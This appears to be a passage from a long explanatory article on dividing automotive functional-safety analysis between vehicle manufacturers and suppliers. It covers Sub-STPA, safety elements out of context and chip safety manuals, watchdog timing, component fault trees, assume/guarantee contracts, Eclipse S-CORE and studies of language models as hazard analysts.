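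CAM-12.3 traces back to CAM-12, and through it to the functional safety requirement and the safety goal. The manufacturer can see that the supplier has considered dropped objects without learning how the software recognises a lorry. If the manufacturer later changes CAM-12, the supplier can find every result that depends on it. The chip maker could repeat these steps one level further down, because the method does not limit the number of levels.

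### Eight elements or two

For their vision subsystem, Nouri and colleagues count 8 elements in the standard diagram and 2 in the supplier's scope. They conclude that analysing the entire system takes about four times the effort and cost of analysing the supplier's scope alone.

This estimate is based on the size of the diagrams, not on measured working time. Effort may depend more on the connections between elements than on the number of elements. Eight elements form 28 possible pairs and two form only one, so the supplier could save even more than estimated. But in Sub-STPA the manufacturer still has to analyze the other six elements. The industry as a whole saves work mainly because four suppliers no longer each draw their own diagram of the car.

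Accuracy seems a better reason than cost to use the small diagram. A camera supplier that models the whole car has to guess how the other parts behave. For example, the software that combines the sensors may give more weight to the camera or the radar depending on the weather and the object's material, which is outside a camera specialist's expertise. A wrong guess could make a dangerous camera error look harmless.

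### What the interviews can and cannot support

The counts on secrecy are the study's most reliable result because the experts were describing conditions they knew from their own work. Eight experts also reported that suppliers lack the full list of scenarios, but this figure is less clear because the paper does not show that the other six disagreed.

The preference for Sub-STPA is weaker evidence. All 14 experts came from Swedish industry, although many had worked with companies elsewhere. Even if they had been a random sample of safety engineers, a result of 11 out of 14 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to 95 per cent.

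The blinding was also limited, because it hid the names of the two methods but everyone could see that one diagram was much smaller. Most of the experts had also just confirmed that suppliers know little about the rest of the car, so recommending a method that requires such knowledge would have been odd.

The study's main limitation is that its example was hypothetical and no supplier tried the method on a product. The study shows that experts consider Sub-STPA suitable for suppliers, but it does not show that the method finds as many hazards as the standard one. Nouri and colleagues suggested a detailed case study as the next step. Nouri's doctoral thesis, *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (2026), includes the interview study as one of nine papers but lists no later trial of Sub-STPA. It proposes hazard analysis by language models as an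 alternative way to speed up the work.

### An interaction that no supplier can see

A case study should test what happens when the manufacturer misses an interaction. For example, the camera might need the headlamps on full beam to recognise an unlit lorry 150 metres ahead, while the lighting system, from a fifth supplier, dips the beam whenever the camera reports oncoming traffic. A correct report from the camera would then prevent it from recognising the lorry at that distance.

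An analyst with a diagram of the whole car could follow this loop from the camera to the headlamps and back. In Sub-STPA, the camera supplier's analysis covers only light coming in from outside, and the lighting supplier's covers only a request to dip the beam. If the manufacturer has left the headlamps out of the motorway function's diagram, neither supplier is likely to notice the problem, however careful its own analysis is.

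The suppliers could reduce this risk by returning their assumptions along with their results. "Detection at 150 metres assumes full beam" reveals little about the camera, and it might prompt the manufacturer to check who controls the beam. At the vehicle level, Nouri and colleagues treat the list of hazards as incomplete if an unsafe control action leads to none of them. A supplier could likewise report any suspicious behaviour that none of its inherited requirements forbids. However, this would help only with behaviour that looks dangerous when the camera is considered alone, so it would miss the dipping of the headlamps.

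### Fault trees for the inside of a part

The engineering association SAE International gives suppliers different advice in J3187, its *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* (2022) for the car industry. According to Nouri and colleagues, J3187 distinguishes vehicle, system and subsystem levels, but recommends fault trees or design FMEA over STPA for subsystems. In earlier research, one team found STPA most useful at the vehicle level, and another thought it might not be sufficient for the details of subsystems and software.

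This advice has good practical reasons behind it. The camera supplier has to show that it meets its 2.5 FIT target, but STPA does not produce failure rates. An FMEA also covers individual components that would never appear in a control diagram, and engineers already have standard ways to combine fault trees from different companies.

Nouri and colleagues object that suppliers would then be unable to use STPA, and that nobody could systematically trace results between the two companies. The second objection is not very convincing, because the supplier could put a violation of CAM-12 at the top of a fault tree just as easily as it can start Sub-STPA from CAM-12. A better reason to use STPA inside the camera is that software can work as designed and still cause danger. Engineers could enter "deletes the lorry too soon" in an FMEA if they thought of it, but STPA's four patterns lead them to look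 for it.

It would therefore make sense to analyse the camera's hardware with FMEA and fault trees, and its recognition software with Sub-STPA. This judgement is based on how the methods work, since the interview study did not compare Sub-STPA with FMEA or fault trees.

SAE has since extended J3187 to all industries in a revised edition of the *Recommended Practices* (2023). It has also issued a full standard, J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which defines the method's terms, steps and deliverables. Companies can use J3307 to meet contractual requirements, and its scope includes supplier processes. A manufacturer could therefore name it in a DIA instead of describing the method there. The published scope does not mention how two companies should divide a single analysis. In Germany, VDA (2025) includes STPA in a volume of methods, alongside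 FMEA and fault tree analysis.

### A manufacturer analyses the whole car

Sub-STPA depends on a thorough analysis by the manufacturer. In *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the Chinese car maker BYD, does one. They put everything that can move the car sideways into one control diagram, from the driver down to the wheels, whereas engineers have often analysed front-wheel steering, rear-wheel steering, lane keeping and stability control as separate systems.

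They then work through one unsafe control action, in which the driving system fails to steer in a bend. One possible cause is that stability control brakes individual wheels, which turns the car and works against the steering. The resulting requirement is to define the two functions so that they don't conflict. The conflict resembles the interaction in the US lane-centering study, and again neither system's supplier would be likely to find it alone.

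Other causes lead to requirements that the manufacturer can pass on to suppliers. The camera needs performance limits for an aged lens and tests in strong backlight, and the radar needs tests for electromagnetic interference. These requirements all come from the same analysis, although some concern faults and others concern parts that work as built.

STPA has no risk ratings, so Zhong and colleagues add the severity, exposure and controllability ratings from ISO 26262. They rate the missing steering command ASIL B on a motorway bend and ASIL C in a town with pedestrians at the roadside. For the ASIL B rating, they assume that the driver can easily correct the car (C1). With C3, as in the motorway example, it would be ASIL D. A supplier given such an ASIL by the manufacturer would still need to know what was assumed about the driver.

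STPA found 67.7 per cent more causes than FMEA in one application and 42.1 per cent more than a fault tree in another. These figures probably overstate its advantage, because the STPA prompts also covered cyberattacks, mechanical damage and driver mistakes, and because the number of causes depends on how finely the analysts divide them. The paper is better evidence that a manufacturer can build such a diagram than that the diagram makes the car safer. It does not describe how suppliers would continue the analysis.

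The manufacturer also has to decide which of the resulting requirements to deal with first. Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, write that STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements for a system as complex as an autonomous vehicle and its surroundings. They score each requirement by the type of remedy (40 per cent of the score), whether existing regulations already cover it (30 per cent), and the time and cost of implementing it (15 per cent each). They tested the method on air taxis with the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. In a supply chain, time and cost depend on which company does the work. A requirement that the manufacturer's programmers could meet in a week might force the camera supplier to design a new chip, so a ranking the manufacturer made alone could be badly wrong.

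### Language models as analysts

Much of this work consists of writing long lists, and researchers have tried using large language models for it. In an early attempt, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT for an STPA of automatic emergency braking. The researchers found ChatGPT too unreliable without human help, but thought that a careful combination of ChatGPT and human analysts might outperform human experts.

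Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, automated the manufacturer's hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Their tool needed only the item definition as input and finished in less than a day, excluding expert reviews. In early tests without any description of the function, the model produced sensible hazards for emergency braking, which is well documented in public, but not for a newer function that steers around obstacles. Good test results on familiar functions may therefore partly reflect the model's training data.

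Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on STPA using an example from the *STPA Handbook*, an aircraft's wheel brakes. They gave the model a picture of the complete control diagram and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions and 49 of the scenarios to be correct and useful. But 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards in the prompt that came from other systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect data. The reviewers accepted all 22, so they were probably generous.

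Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, ran a harder test. They collected 3,000 cases from real industrial HARAs, all about a car that produces unwanted driving force, and set 1,000 aside to test nine models. They compared the models' risk ratings with those of certified safety engineers. The best model scored 0.261 on a measure that gives rare and common ASILs equal weight and equals 1 for perfect answers. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, they gave a QM rating to 41.0 per cent of the cases that needed an ASIL, up from 14.9 per cent without this step. Two engineers who independently reviewed the cases agreed on about 90 per cent of the entries.

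The models were particularly weak at rating controllability, and a simple program with a few fixed rules did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. In one case, a car travelling at 40 km/h is already slowing down when a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated controllability C1, which gives ASIL B, while the model chose C3, which gives ASIL D. Overrating the risk in this case would only make the brakes more expensive, but underrating a risk could be dangerous.

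The models also left out details that affect the risk, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. One published example may be unfair, because the model loses credit for not mentioning a downhill road that is also missing from the printed scenario. The benchmark covers only one malfunction, and its scores may be out of date because stronger models have appeared since the test.

Under Sub-STPA, the supplier would not have to rate controllability, because it inherits its requirements and their ASILs. A language model might therefore be more useful to a supplier looking for unsafe outputs and their causes than to a manufacturer rating risks. The studies so far do not test this, since none gave a model only one supplier's share of the analysis.

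### The model's provider as another company

Uploading a diagram to a language model that runs on its provider's computers shares the diagram with another company. Raeisdanaei and colleagues could upload their complete diagram because it was already public, but the motorway function's diagram would contain confidential information from the manufacturer and four suppliers.

*Towards automated data analysis* (2026), a paper on estimating risks with language models, notes that users can't be sure what happens to data they enter unless the model runs on their own premises. The most advanced models usually can't be run that way. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to their own language-model tool for STPA and derived rules for the tool from the results. One rule is to store as little data as possible, so by default the tool logs only a digital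 fingerprint of each prompt and answer. This protects the log, but a hosted model still receives the full prompt.

Some companies already keep the model in-house. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues used a car company's own language model for the last stage of their study. Gültekin (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, ran models locally for a forestry project because data protection rules limited what the project could share. The 12 experts in that study found the models helpful for first drafts and double-checking.

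Removing names is another option. Wu and colleagues had all vehicle, project and supplier names removed from their cases before publication. This works reasonably well for a traffic situation, which looks much the same for any car. It would protect the camera's control diagram less, because the structure itself is confidential.

Using an in-house model also leaves open whether the manufacturer may give it a supplier's documents. The DIA already lists the shared tools, so it would be a natural place to record which documents may go into which model. A neutral firm could also use a model to check every supplier's design and report only the conflicts. None of these studies tried that, and even a short warning such as "the camera and the radar use the same voltage regulator" would reveal something about each supplier's design to the other.

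## Components developed before the vehicle is known

In the example so far, suppliers have built parts to meet the manufacturer's requirements. But the chip maker probably designed the central computer's processor before the manufacturer had defined the motorway function, and it sells the same chip for many different vehicles. Suppliers develop many operating systems and sensors this way too, because developing a new one for each car model would cost far too much.

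A chip maker that designs a processor before the vehicle is known cannot tell how long the car can tolerate the processor freezing, or whether a second computer is ready to take over. ISO 26262 lets the chip maker work from documented assumptions. A *safety element out of context* (SEooC) is a safety-related element that a company develops for an assumed use rather than for a specific item. According to the standard, as quoted in *Certify the Uncertified* (2022), an SEooC is meant for different items "when the validity of its assumptions can be established during integration".

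According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, the idea of a safety element out of context (SEooC) initially confused chip makers, and many were highly critical of ISO 26262 because of it. Most have since adapted, including to the large amount of documentation. One SEooC can also contain others. A driver assistance chip, for example, contains several complex design blocks that their makers also develop as SEooCs, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Distributed Development Of IP And SoC In Compliance With Automotive ISO 26262*.

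### From an assumed use to a safety manual

For the processor in the example, the procedure might look like this:

1. **Assume a use.** The chip maker assumes that the processor will run driving software in a car's central computer.
2. **Assume safety requirements and an ASIL.** One requirement might be "Report a wrong calculation within 10 ms (ASIL D)."
3. **Develop the chip to these requirements.** The chip maker does the design, analysis and testing that ISO 26262 calls for at ASIL D.
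4. **Publish the assumptions.** They go into a *safety manual*, which also explains how to integrate, configure and test the chip. Intertek (2026), a testing company, lists the safety requirements, safety analyses and validation results as other parts of the package.
5. **Check the assumptions against the real system.** This is the job of the *integrator*, the company that builds the chip into something larger. Here that is the computer supplier.

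The conditions the integrator has to fulfil are called *assumptions of use*. Clause 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) contains the detailed guidance on SEooCs. Part 10 is only informative, and the other parts take precedence if they conflict with it.

NXP's *Safety Manual for MPC5777C* (2017) gives a real example, for a processor designed for uses up to ASIL D. Without a particular application, NXP could not define a specific safety function for the chip, so it assumed a very general one, in which the processor reads instructions and data from memory, executes the instructions and writes back the results. The manual then lists numbered assumptions about the system around the chip. Here are four of them, with what they would mean for the motorway function.

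| Number | NXP's assumption | Consequence for the motorway function |
|---|---|---|
| SM_200 | The system enters a safe state whenever the processor enters one of its own | Another part must be able to brake the car |
| SM_043 | The system monitors the processor's error signal and reacts to it | The computer needs a separate circuit that reads the signal |
| SM_019 | The application treats repeated restarts as a failure | Someone has to write software that recognises them |
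| SM_212 | The processor switches fully off and on again within the time allowed for hidden faults, typically one trip | The computer should not stay on for days, for instance to download updates |

The first assumption is the most demanding for an automated car. NXP counts a processor as safe when it is working correctly, reporting an error, resetting or completely unpowered. If the car's central computer loses power at 130 km/h, the car is safe only if something else can control it.

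Under ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, the integrator of a software component has to compare the assumed safety requirements with the real ones and check that the assumptions of use hold. If they do not, the integrator must add safety measures or choose a different component. The integrator must also implement any safety requirements the component does not cover and justify any departure from the manual.

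The integrator may not be able to do this alone. Only the vehicle manufacturer knows whether the central computer will stay on overnight while the car charges, so the computer supplier has to ask the manufacturer about SM_212.

### A watchdog that reacts too late

NXP's processor contains two cores that do the same calculations, one of them two clock cycles behind, and a circuit that compares the results. This catches most errors in a single core. But a single cause, such as a disturbance in the power supply, might affect both cores in the same way, and the circuit would then detect no difference.

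For such cases, NXP recommends a *watchdog*, a timer outside the processor. The processor must signal it at regular intervals. If the signals stop, the watchdog treats the processor as failed and starts a safe reaction. Under assumption SM_041, the system must reach its safe state within the fault tolerant time interval, which is 500 ms for the braking goal in the example.

Suppose the maker of the processor in the example had specifically assumed a watchdog that reacts within 100 ms. The computer supplier's watchdog needs up to 220 ms, because it waits until two signals, sent 100 ms apart, are missing and then takes 20 ms to disconnect the processor. The supplier chose the 100 ms interval because the manufacturer's driving software sometimes keeps the processor busy for 60 ms at a time.

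| Step after the processor freezes | As the chip maker assumed (ms) | In this car (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog disconnects the processor | 100 | 220 |
| Small backup processor takes over | 150 | 150 |
| Brakes build up force | 170 | 170 |
| Total | 420 | 540 |

The car now reacts 40 ms too late. NXP expects the integrator to start with an impact analysis in such a case. Embitel, an engineering firm, lists three possible outcomes: accepting the difference, changing the item or its safety concept, or changing the component.

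The most obvious change to the vehicle is a faster watchdog. With a signal every 40 ms, it would react within 100 ms. However, the driving software's 60 ms blocks could then trigger needless resets on the motorway, so the manufacturer would have to pay its programmers to break them up. Who pays for the changes to the computer probably depends on whether the 100 ms limit was in the requirements when the supplier quoted its price.

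The manufacturer could instead keep the slow watchdog and increase the distance to the vehicle ahead. At 130 km/h, the car covers 1.4 metres in 40 ms. Increasing the distance would need no new hardware, but the manufacturer would have to repeat its simulations and would have no time in reserve.

Changing the chip would probably be the most expensive solution. The chip maker could add a second timer with its own clock and power supply, but a new version could take longer than the car project allows. The chip maker would probably pay for it only if other customers wanted it too. Otherwise the computer supplier or the vehicle manufacturer would have to pay for a special version, which would no longer be a generic product.

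Another option may be to argue that the difference is harmless. If the brake system detects within 60 ms that commands have stopped arriving and starts to brake by itself, the car brakes after 230 ms, however slow the watchdog is. This argument fails if the processor freezes while its network interface keeps repeating the last command, unless each command contains a counter that the brake system can check, like the one in the camera's pictures. The computer supplier would have to make this argument and pay for the analysis, and the brake supplier might charge for test results that support it.

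If no remedy is as effective as the measure originally assumed, NXP requires the integrator to estimate how much the failure rate rises. Microchip, another chip maker, has almost the same rule and adds that its own failure analysis is not valid unless the integrator follows it. Suppose that only the external watchdog can catch certain processor failures, which have a rate of 0.5 FIT, and that a fast watchdog catches 90 per cent of them, leaving 0.05 FIT. If the slow watchdog is assumed to catch none of them, all 0.5 FIT remain, and the central computer's total might rise from 2.7 to 3.15 FIT, which exceeds its 3.0 FIT share of the budget.

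### What each side can keep to itself

The computer supplier can compare the chip maker's assumptions with its own design without telling the chip maker anything about the car. The manufacturer's hazard analysis can therefore stay confidential. In return, the chip maker reveals what its product needs and what it promises, but not how it achieves this. (Researchers have also turned such pairs of assumptions and guarantees into formal contracts.)

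Chip makers often publish some safety documents and restrict access to others. NXP makes its manual public but gives customers the detailed failure analysis only on request. STMicroelectronics publishes a manual for its STM8AF chips but shows the evaluation report behind it only under a confidentiality agreement.

This protection weakens when the computer supplier's design does not fit the manual's assumptions, because asking whether a 220 ms watchdog is acceptable reveals part of that design. NXP also requires customers to report every failure of the processor in the field. A more serious limitation is that the manual can contain only the assumptions the chip maker knows it has made. If its engineers assumed that every car switches off at night but did not write this down, the computer supplier has no stated assumption to check.

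The same approach works for hazards that arise without a fault. According to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, the supplier also documents the conditions that trigger weaknesses in its part. For the camera, one entry could be "low sun within 10 degrees of the direction of travel". The manufacturer could act on this without learning how the recognition software works.

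### What it costs

Developing a component as an SEooC moves work from the supplier to the integrator. ZVEI warns that companies can easily overlook this work when they consider using an SEooC. The lists of requirements are long partly because they have to cover every customer. Microchip calls the software duties in *System-level Software Safety Requirements* a "superset" and leaves the integrator to check the final application against them. The computer supplier has to read every entry, even if only to show that it does not apply.

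Some entries are also hard to interpret. NXP classes the watchdog assumption as one that applies "under certain conditions", but names no condition and states only that an external timer "may improve" protection against shared causes. Engineers could read this as either advice or an obligation. A conference abstract by Martin Oberkönig, published by IQPC, suggests that such vagueness can be deliberate, because suppliers sometimes keep the scope of an SEooC "fuzzy for flexibility". Oberkönig compares the integrator's task to a jigsaw puzzle in which it may be unclear whether another piece already satisfies an assumption.

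Chip suppliers can do some of the component matching. NXP (2026) published a note on connecting its power supply and safety chips to processors from its competitor Infineon. A computer supplier that uses one of these combinations has less matching to do, but it still has to check the combination against the car it will be used in.

Customers may also pay for safety they do not need. A chip maker that wants to sell to everyone has a reason to develop to ASIL D, even if half its customers need only ASIL B, and the price then includes the extra development cost for all of them. ZVEI notes that an SEooC also often contains unneeded functions, and that the integrator has to deal with them, for instance by making sure they stay switched off. Removing them would create a special version for one project and undermine the supplier's argument that it has qualified one product for many uses.

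Optional settings also make testing expensive. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) explains that the maker of a configurable chip design should verify every configuration or argue that this is unnecessary. A design with 20 on-off settings has more than a million configurations, of which a single car uses only one.

The most dangerous problem is an assumption that nobody checks. This can happen without carelessness, because the computer supplier may believe that the manufacturer is dealing with SM_212, while the manufacturer has never seen the processor's manual. There is little public evidence on how often this happens, because records of these checks are usually confidential. Reviewers could look for unchecked assumptions fairly easily by asking for a single list that gives a name and a piece of evidence for every assumption.

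### Software that already exists

The maker of an SEooC follows ISO 26262 during development, although it does not know the vehicle. Much existing software, by contrast, comes from developers who never intended to follow the standard. A company can still reuse such software in a safety-related system, but it has to collect evidence that the software is suitable. Clause 12 of Part 8 of the standard covers this process, called *qualification*.

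Clause 12 does not suit every program, so ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024) adds a way to choose the right amount of work. The company grades the software's provenance (its origin) from P1 to P3 and its complexity from C1 to C3. P1 means the developers followed a suitable standard, such as one from aviation. P2 means there are gaps, but they are acceptable or manageable, and P3 covers everything else. C1 means no measure indicates high complexity, C2 means the software is complex but still acceptable, and C3 covers everything else.

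| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| C2 | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| C3 | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

For Class I, the company follows clause 12. For Class II, it has to plan additional work, which may include analysing the software's design retrospectively. A P1 and C2 program may move to Class I if the evidence suggests a low risk, and a P2 and C1 program moves to Class II if the gaps require extra safety activities.

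Suppose the camera supplier wants to use a free image-processing library that volunteers wrote without a formal process. Such a library is P3. If it is small and simple, it falls into Class II, and the supplier can plan the missing analyses and tests. If it is too complex to verify with reasonable effort, ISO advises against using it for safety.

The boundary between the two routes is not always clear. *Certify the Uncertified* examines whether Jailhouse could count as an SEooC. Jailhouse is an open-source hypervisor, a program that lets several operating systems share one computer, and its developers did not write it for cars. The paper argues that Jailhouse could count as an SEooC if its development turned out to comply with ISO 26262, and perhaps after changes if it did not, but describes certification as a long way off. Since an SEooC must be developed "in accordance with ISO 26262",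 qualification after the fact seems the more natural route for such a program.

STMicroelectronics evaluated the STM8AF under clause 13, which covers existing hardware, but wrote its manual as if for a safety element out of context (SEooC), with assumptions and requirements for the user. The integrator therefore makes much the same checks under either approach. The evidence behind the manual differs, so the integrator has good reason to ask for the evaluation report.

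### Eclipse S-CORE and the missing supplier

With open-source software, the integrator can read all the code, but there may be no supplier to take responsibility for it. The car industry's most prominent attempt to solve this problem is Eclipse S-CORE, a shared software platform that provides a car's applications with basic services such as communication, data storage and logging. *The Eclipse Foundation Launches the S-CORE Project* (Harris, 2025) lists BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Bosch among the project's supporters.

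According to a VDA memorandum, the partners in Eclipse S-CORE planned the first complete release ready for series production for 2026. Safety work has progressed more slowly. The project withdrew version 0.6 because some modules were incompatible. AEEmobility's *Eclipse SDV* reported the release of version 0.8 on 31 July 2026, and a 0.9 milestone followed. Eclipse S-CORE describes version 0.8 as still "within QM", so it does not yet offer an ASIL. Version 1.0 is supposed to be ready for safety certification.

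Eclipse S-CORE's *Platform Safety Plan*, still a draft, treats both the platform and its modules as SEooCs. The project intends to qualify existing open-source parts under clause 12 or the newer ISO document. The plan's highest level is ASIL B, so for the ASIL D driving software in the example, the manufacturer would need a second, independent way to brake, or a different platform for the most critical functions.

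The plan also leaves out the documents that clause 5 requires for distributed development, including the interface agreement, because the project regards all contributors as one team. Anyone may contribute, but only approved members, who need training in ISO 26262, can add code to the platform. Those who approve changes to safety-related files need a year of relevant professional experience. Outside experts audit the processes, and slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, show a series of seven audits that began in 2024. These measures address how contributors write the software, but they cannot establish whether it suits a particular car.

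That task goes to the user. Eclipse S-CORE's *Platform Safety Manual* lists almost 90 valid assumptions for users of the platform or its modules. It is also a draft, with a placeholder where the assumed safety requirements should be. One assumption is titled "No guarantee on execution time". The manufacturer in the example has given its driving software 120 ms to switch from the camera to the radar, so someone would have to show by other means that messages arrive in time.

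Eclipse S-CORE's *SW-platform Assumptions* assigns duties to roles such as "supplier" and "system integrator". The integrator might be a Tier 1 supplier or the manufacturer, and the document states that "S-CORE does not know which". The integrator must provide an external watchdog or something similar that can start a safe reaction, but the entry gives no time limit. The integrator must also check whether the platform's tests are correct and complete, because the project's integration tests are only for demonstration.

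The platform depends on an operating system that has its own assumptions of use. For one such system, QNX, Eclipse S-CORE's *Assumptions of Use* contains little more than identifiers. The first entry, RST-0001, refers the reader to QNX's safety manual for the text. Anyone can read the platform's code, but only developers with access to that manual can see the conditions for running it safely on QNX and record which restrictions their modules satisfy.

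A manufacturer can pay another company to take on part of this work. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the software company Qorix sells a version of S-CORE with support, long-term maintenance and functional safety documentation. The manufacturer then has a partner that can sign a DIA. But unless the manufacturer tells Qorix about the car, Qorix's product will probably come with assumptions too.

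In the example, the agreement between the manufacturer and the computer supplier should therefore name one company responsible for each of the platform's assumptions. The manufacturer would probably be responsible for "no guarantee on execution time", since its software has to meet the 120 ms limit, and the computer supplier for the external watchdog. Open code makes this division easier because both companies can see what happens when an assumption fails.

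## Failure models and safety contracts that hide the design

A chip's safety manual lists what the chip requires and what its supplier guarantees. To calculate whether the whole car meets its safety goals, the manufacturer also needs to know how each part can fail, in a form that can be combined with information from other suppliers. Suppliers want to provide this without revealing their designs.

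Practitioners have wanted such an arrangement for years. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* draws on three experts, two from car manufacturers and one from a medical device company, who hoped to treat bought-in components as "safety blackboxes". Each component would come with a safety contract that the manufacturer could fit into its argument for the whole car. They could not work this way in 2019 because, they said, a safety-critical component had to be fully transparent, including its design and safety case, before a manufacturer could integrate it. Most of the experts Nouri and colleagues interviewed in 2023 said that suppliers do not offer full transparency. The two accounts are consistent if the first describes what manufacturers need rather than what suppliers give them.

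### A fault tree with connections

A classic fault tree for the motorway function would be one large diagram, and whoever drew it would have to know the inside of every part. A *component fault tree* divides the diagram into one piece per component. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) explains that each piece has *output failure modes*, which are failures visible to other components at the component's output, and *input failure modes*, which are failures that reach the component from outside. A small tree between them shows which internal faults and incoming failures lead to each outgoing failure.

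For the camera in the example, with partly invented numbers, the tree might come down to this:

| Failure at the camera's output | Rate of causes inside the camera (FIT) | Cause arriving from outside |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing from a report marked valid | 2.25 | None |
| The report is marked invalid | 42.75 | None |
| No report arrives for 0.3 seconds | 4 | Voltage dip at the power connection |

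The manufacturer connects the camera's power input to the model of the car's power supply, and its output to the model of the driving software. A program can then work out the smallest combinations of faults that cause the braking hazard. These might include the camera and radar both missing a vehicle, or a single voltage dip that restarts both sensors. The program finds the dip because both suppliers listed the power connection as an input and the manufacturer connected both inputs to the same supply.

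Engineers can turn any component fault tree back into a classic one by removing the connections, according to *ALFRED* (2021), so the two types can express the same things. The practical advantage of component fault trees is that engineers can reuse the camera's tree when the camera goes into another vehicle, and need to model two identical processors only once. *Model-Based Reliability and Safety* (2021) says it is hard to prove one modelling technique better than another, but gives examples where component fault trees reduce complexity and allow reuse.

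The tree's accuracy depends on its author's assumptions about how faults spread. Reiter, Zeller and colleagues (2021) call these assumptions subjective in *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations* and check them by simulating errors in a model of the system. The camera supplier could run such a simulation in-house and give the manufacturer only the result.

### One number for each output

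A complete component fault tree still reveals a good deal about the design, because its internal events have names such as "picture memory" and "image chip clock". The supplier can hide these events by delivering only a table that lists one failure rate for each failure at the output.

This summary omits the connections between outputs. Suppose the camera also reports lane markings, with undetected errors at 2 FIT. A fault in the picture memory, at 0.5 FIT, corrupts both the list of vehicles and the lane markings. If the manufacturer sees only the totals of 2.25 and 2 FIT and treats them as independent, it will calculate that both outputs fail within the same ten-hour period at less than 0.0000001 FIT. The true rate is at least 0.5 FIT, about ten million times as high.

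The supplier can correct this by adding one row, "both reports wrong: 0.5 FIT", without revealing anything about the memory. But it has to know that the manufacturer cares about this combination. A camera with ten outputs has 45 pairs, and the supplier is unlikely to calculate a separate rate for every pair unless asked.

### When a contract is good enough

A failure model describes what happens when something breaks, whereas a *safety contract* states what a component is guaranteed to do and under what conditions. The assumptions and guarantees for a safety element out of context are an informal contract. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, give a mathematical version intended for manufacturers and their suppliers. They wanted to prevent errors that appear only when a manufacturer combines the suppliers' subsystems, and to separate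 the companies' responsibilities precisely.

Their contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is the assumption about the component's surroundings and *G* is the guarantee. Each is a set of permitted histories of the signals at the component's connections. If *M* is the set of histories that the component can actually produce, it satisfies the contract when

*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

Whenever the assumption about the surroundings holds, the component must behave as promised. If the assumption doesn't hold, the component may do anything without violating the contract. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), which has computer-checked proofs, uses the same rule for individual states of a system.

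The manufacturer can write its requirement as a contract too, (*A′*, *G′*). The supplier's contract meets the requirement if it assumes no more and promises no less, or *A* ⊇ *A′* and *G* ⊆ *G′*. Benveniste and colleagues call this *dominance*. Here are two cameras that a manufacturer might compare:

| | Requirement | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed supply voltage | 9 to 16 V | 8 to 17 V | 10 to 16 V |
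| Marks report invalid after a fault within | 100 ms | 90 ms | 60 ms |
| Meets the requirement | | Yes | No |

Camera 2 is faster, but its supplier promises nothing at 9.5 volts, which the car's power supply may deliver.

If the camera satisfies the supplier's contract, and that contract dominates the requirement, the camera also satisfies the requirement. The manufacturer can check dominance on its own by comparing the contract with the requirement, without seeing the design. It still needs evidence, such as a test report or an assessment, that the camera satisfies the contract.

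Two contracts fit together when one component's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. Suppose the driving software assumes that it will be notified of a camera fault within 150 ms. The camera supplier guarantees to report a fault within 100 ms, the network takes 20 ms and the computer takes 30 ms, so the total of 150 ms just meets the limit. If a longer self-test raises the camera's time to 180 ms, the total becomes 230 ms, and a program can flag the mismatch immediately.

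Benveniste and colleagues define compatibility much more loosely. They count components as compatible if at least one environment would satisfy every component's assumptions. By this definition, the camera that needs full beam at night is compatible with the lighting system that dips the beam for oncoming traffic, because both work on an empty road. The manufacturer therefore has to check that the components work together in all the traffic in which the function will operate.

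When two components fit, their combined contract includes both guarantees. Its assumption can be weaker than the two original assumptions together, because each component may already provide some of what the other needs. For example, the rest of the car no longer has to provide the driving software's 150 ms.

Computers can check simple contracts. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) does this for contracts made up of linear constraints and proves a safety property for two simulated vehicles. Two of the five researchers worked for the car supplier DENSO. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) adds probabilities, so a contract can also cover reliability. A promise such as "recognises every lorry" is much harder to express in this form than a time limit or a voltage.

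### Safety cases in modules

Contracts also offer a way to divide the safety case. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), McGeorge and Glomsrud of the assessment firm DNV propose two kinds of module. A component module contains the argument that a component keeps its guarantee if its assumptions hold. A separate module for each connection contains the argument that what one side provides is enough to meet the other side's assumptions.

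In the example, the camera supplier would write the argument that the camera marks its report invalid within 100 ms. The manufacturer would write the connection module, which would contain the sum of 100, 20 and 30 ms. If the manufacturer later switches camera suppliers, it needs a new camera module and must revise the connection modules around it, but the driving software's module stays the same. McGeorge and Glomsrud add an explicit assumption between a component's guarantee and the system's guarantee to make this possible.

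The method was developed to control complexity, but it also helps suppliers keep their designs secret. The camera supplier could show its module to an outside assessor and give the manufacturer only the contract and the assessor's report. The manufacturer would then have to rely on the assessor's judgment of everything inside the camera.

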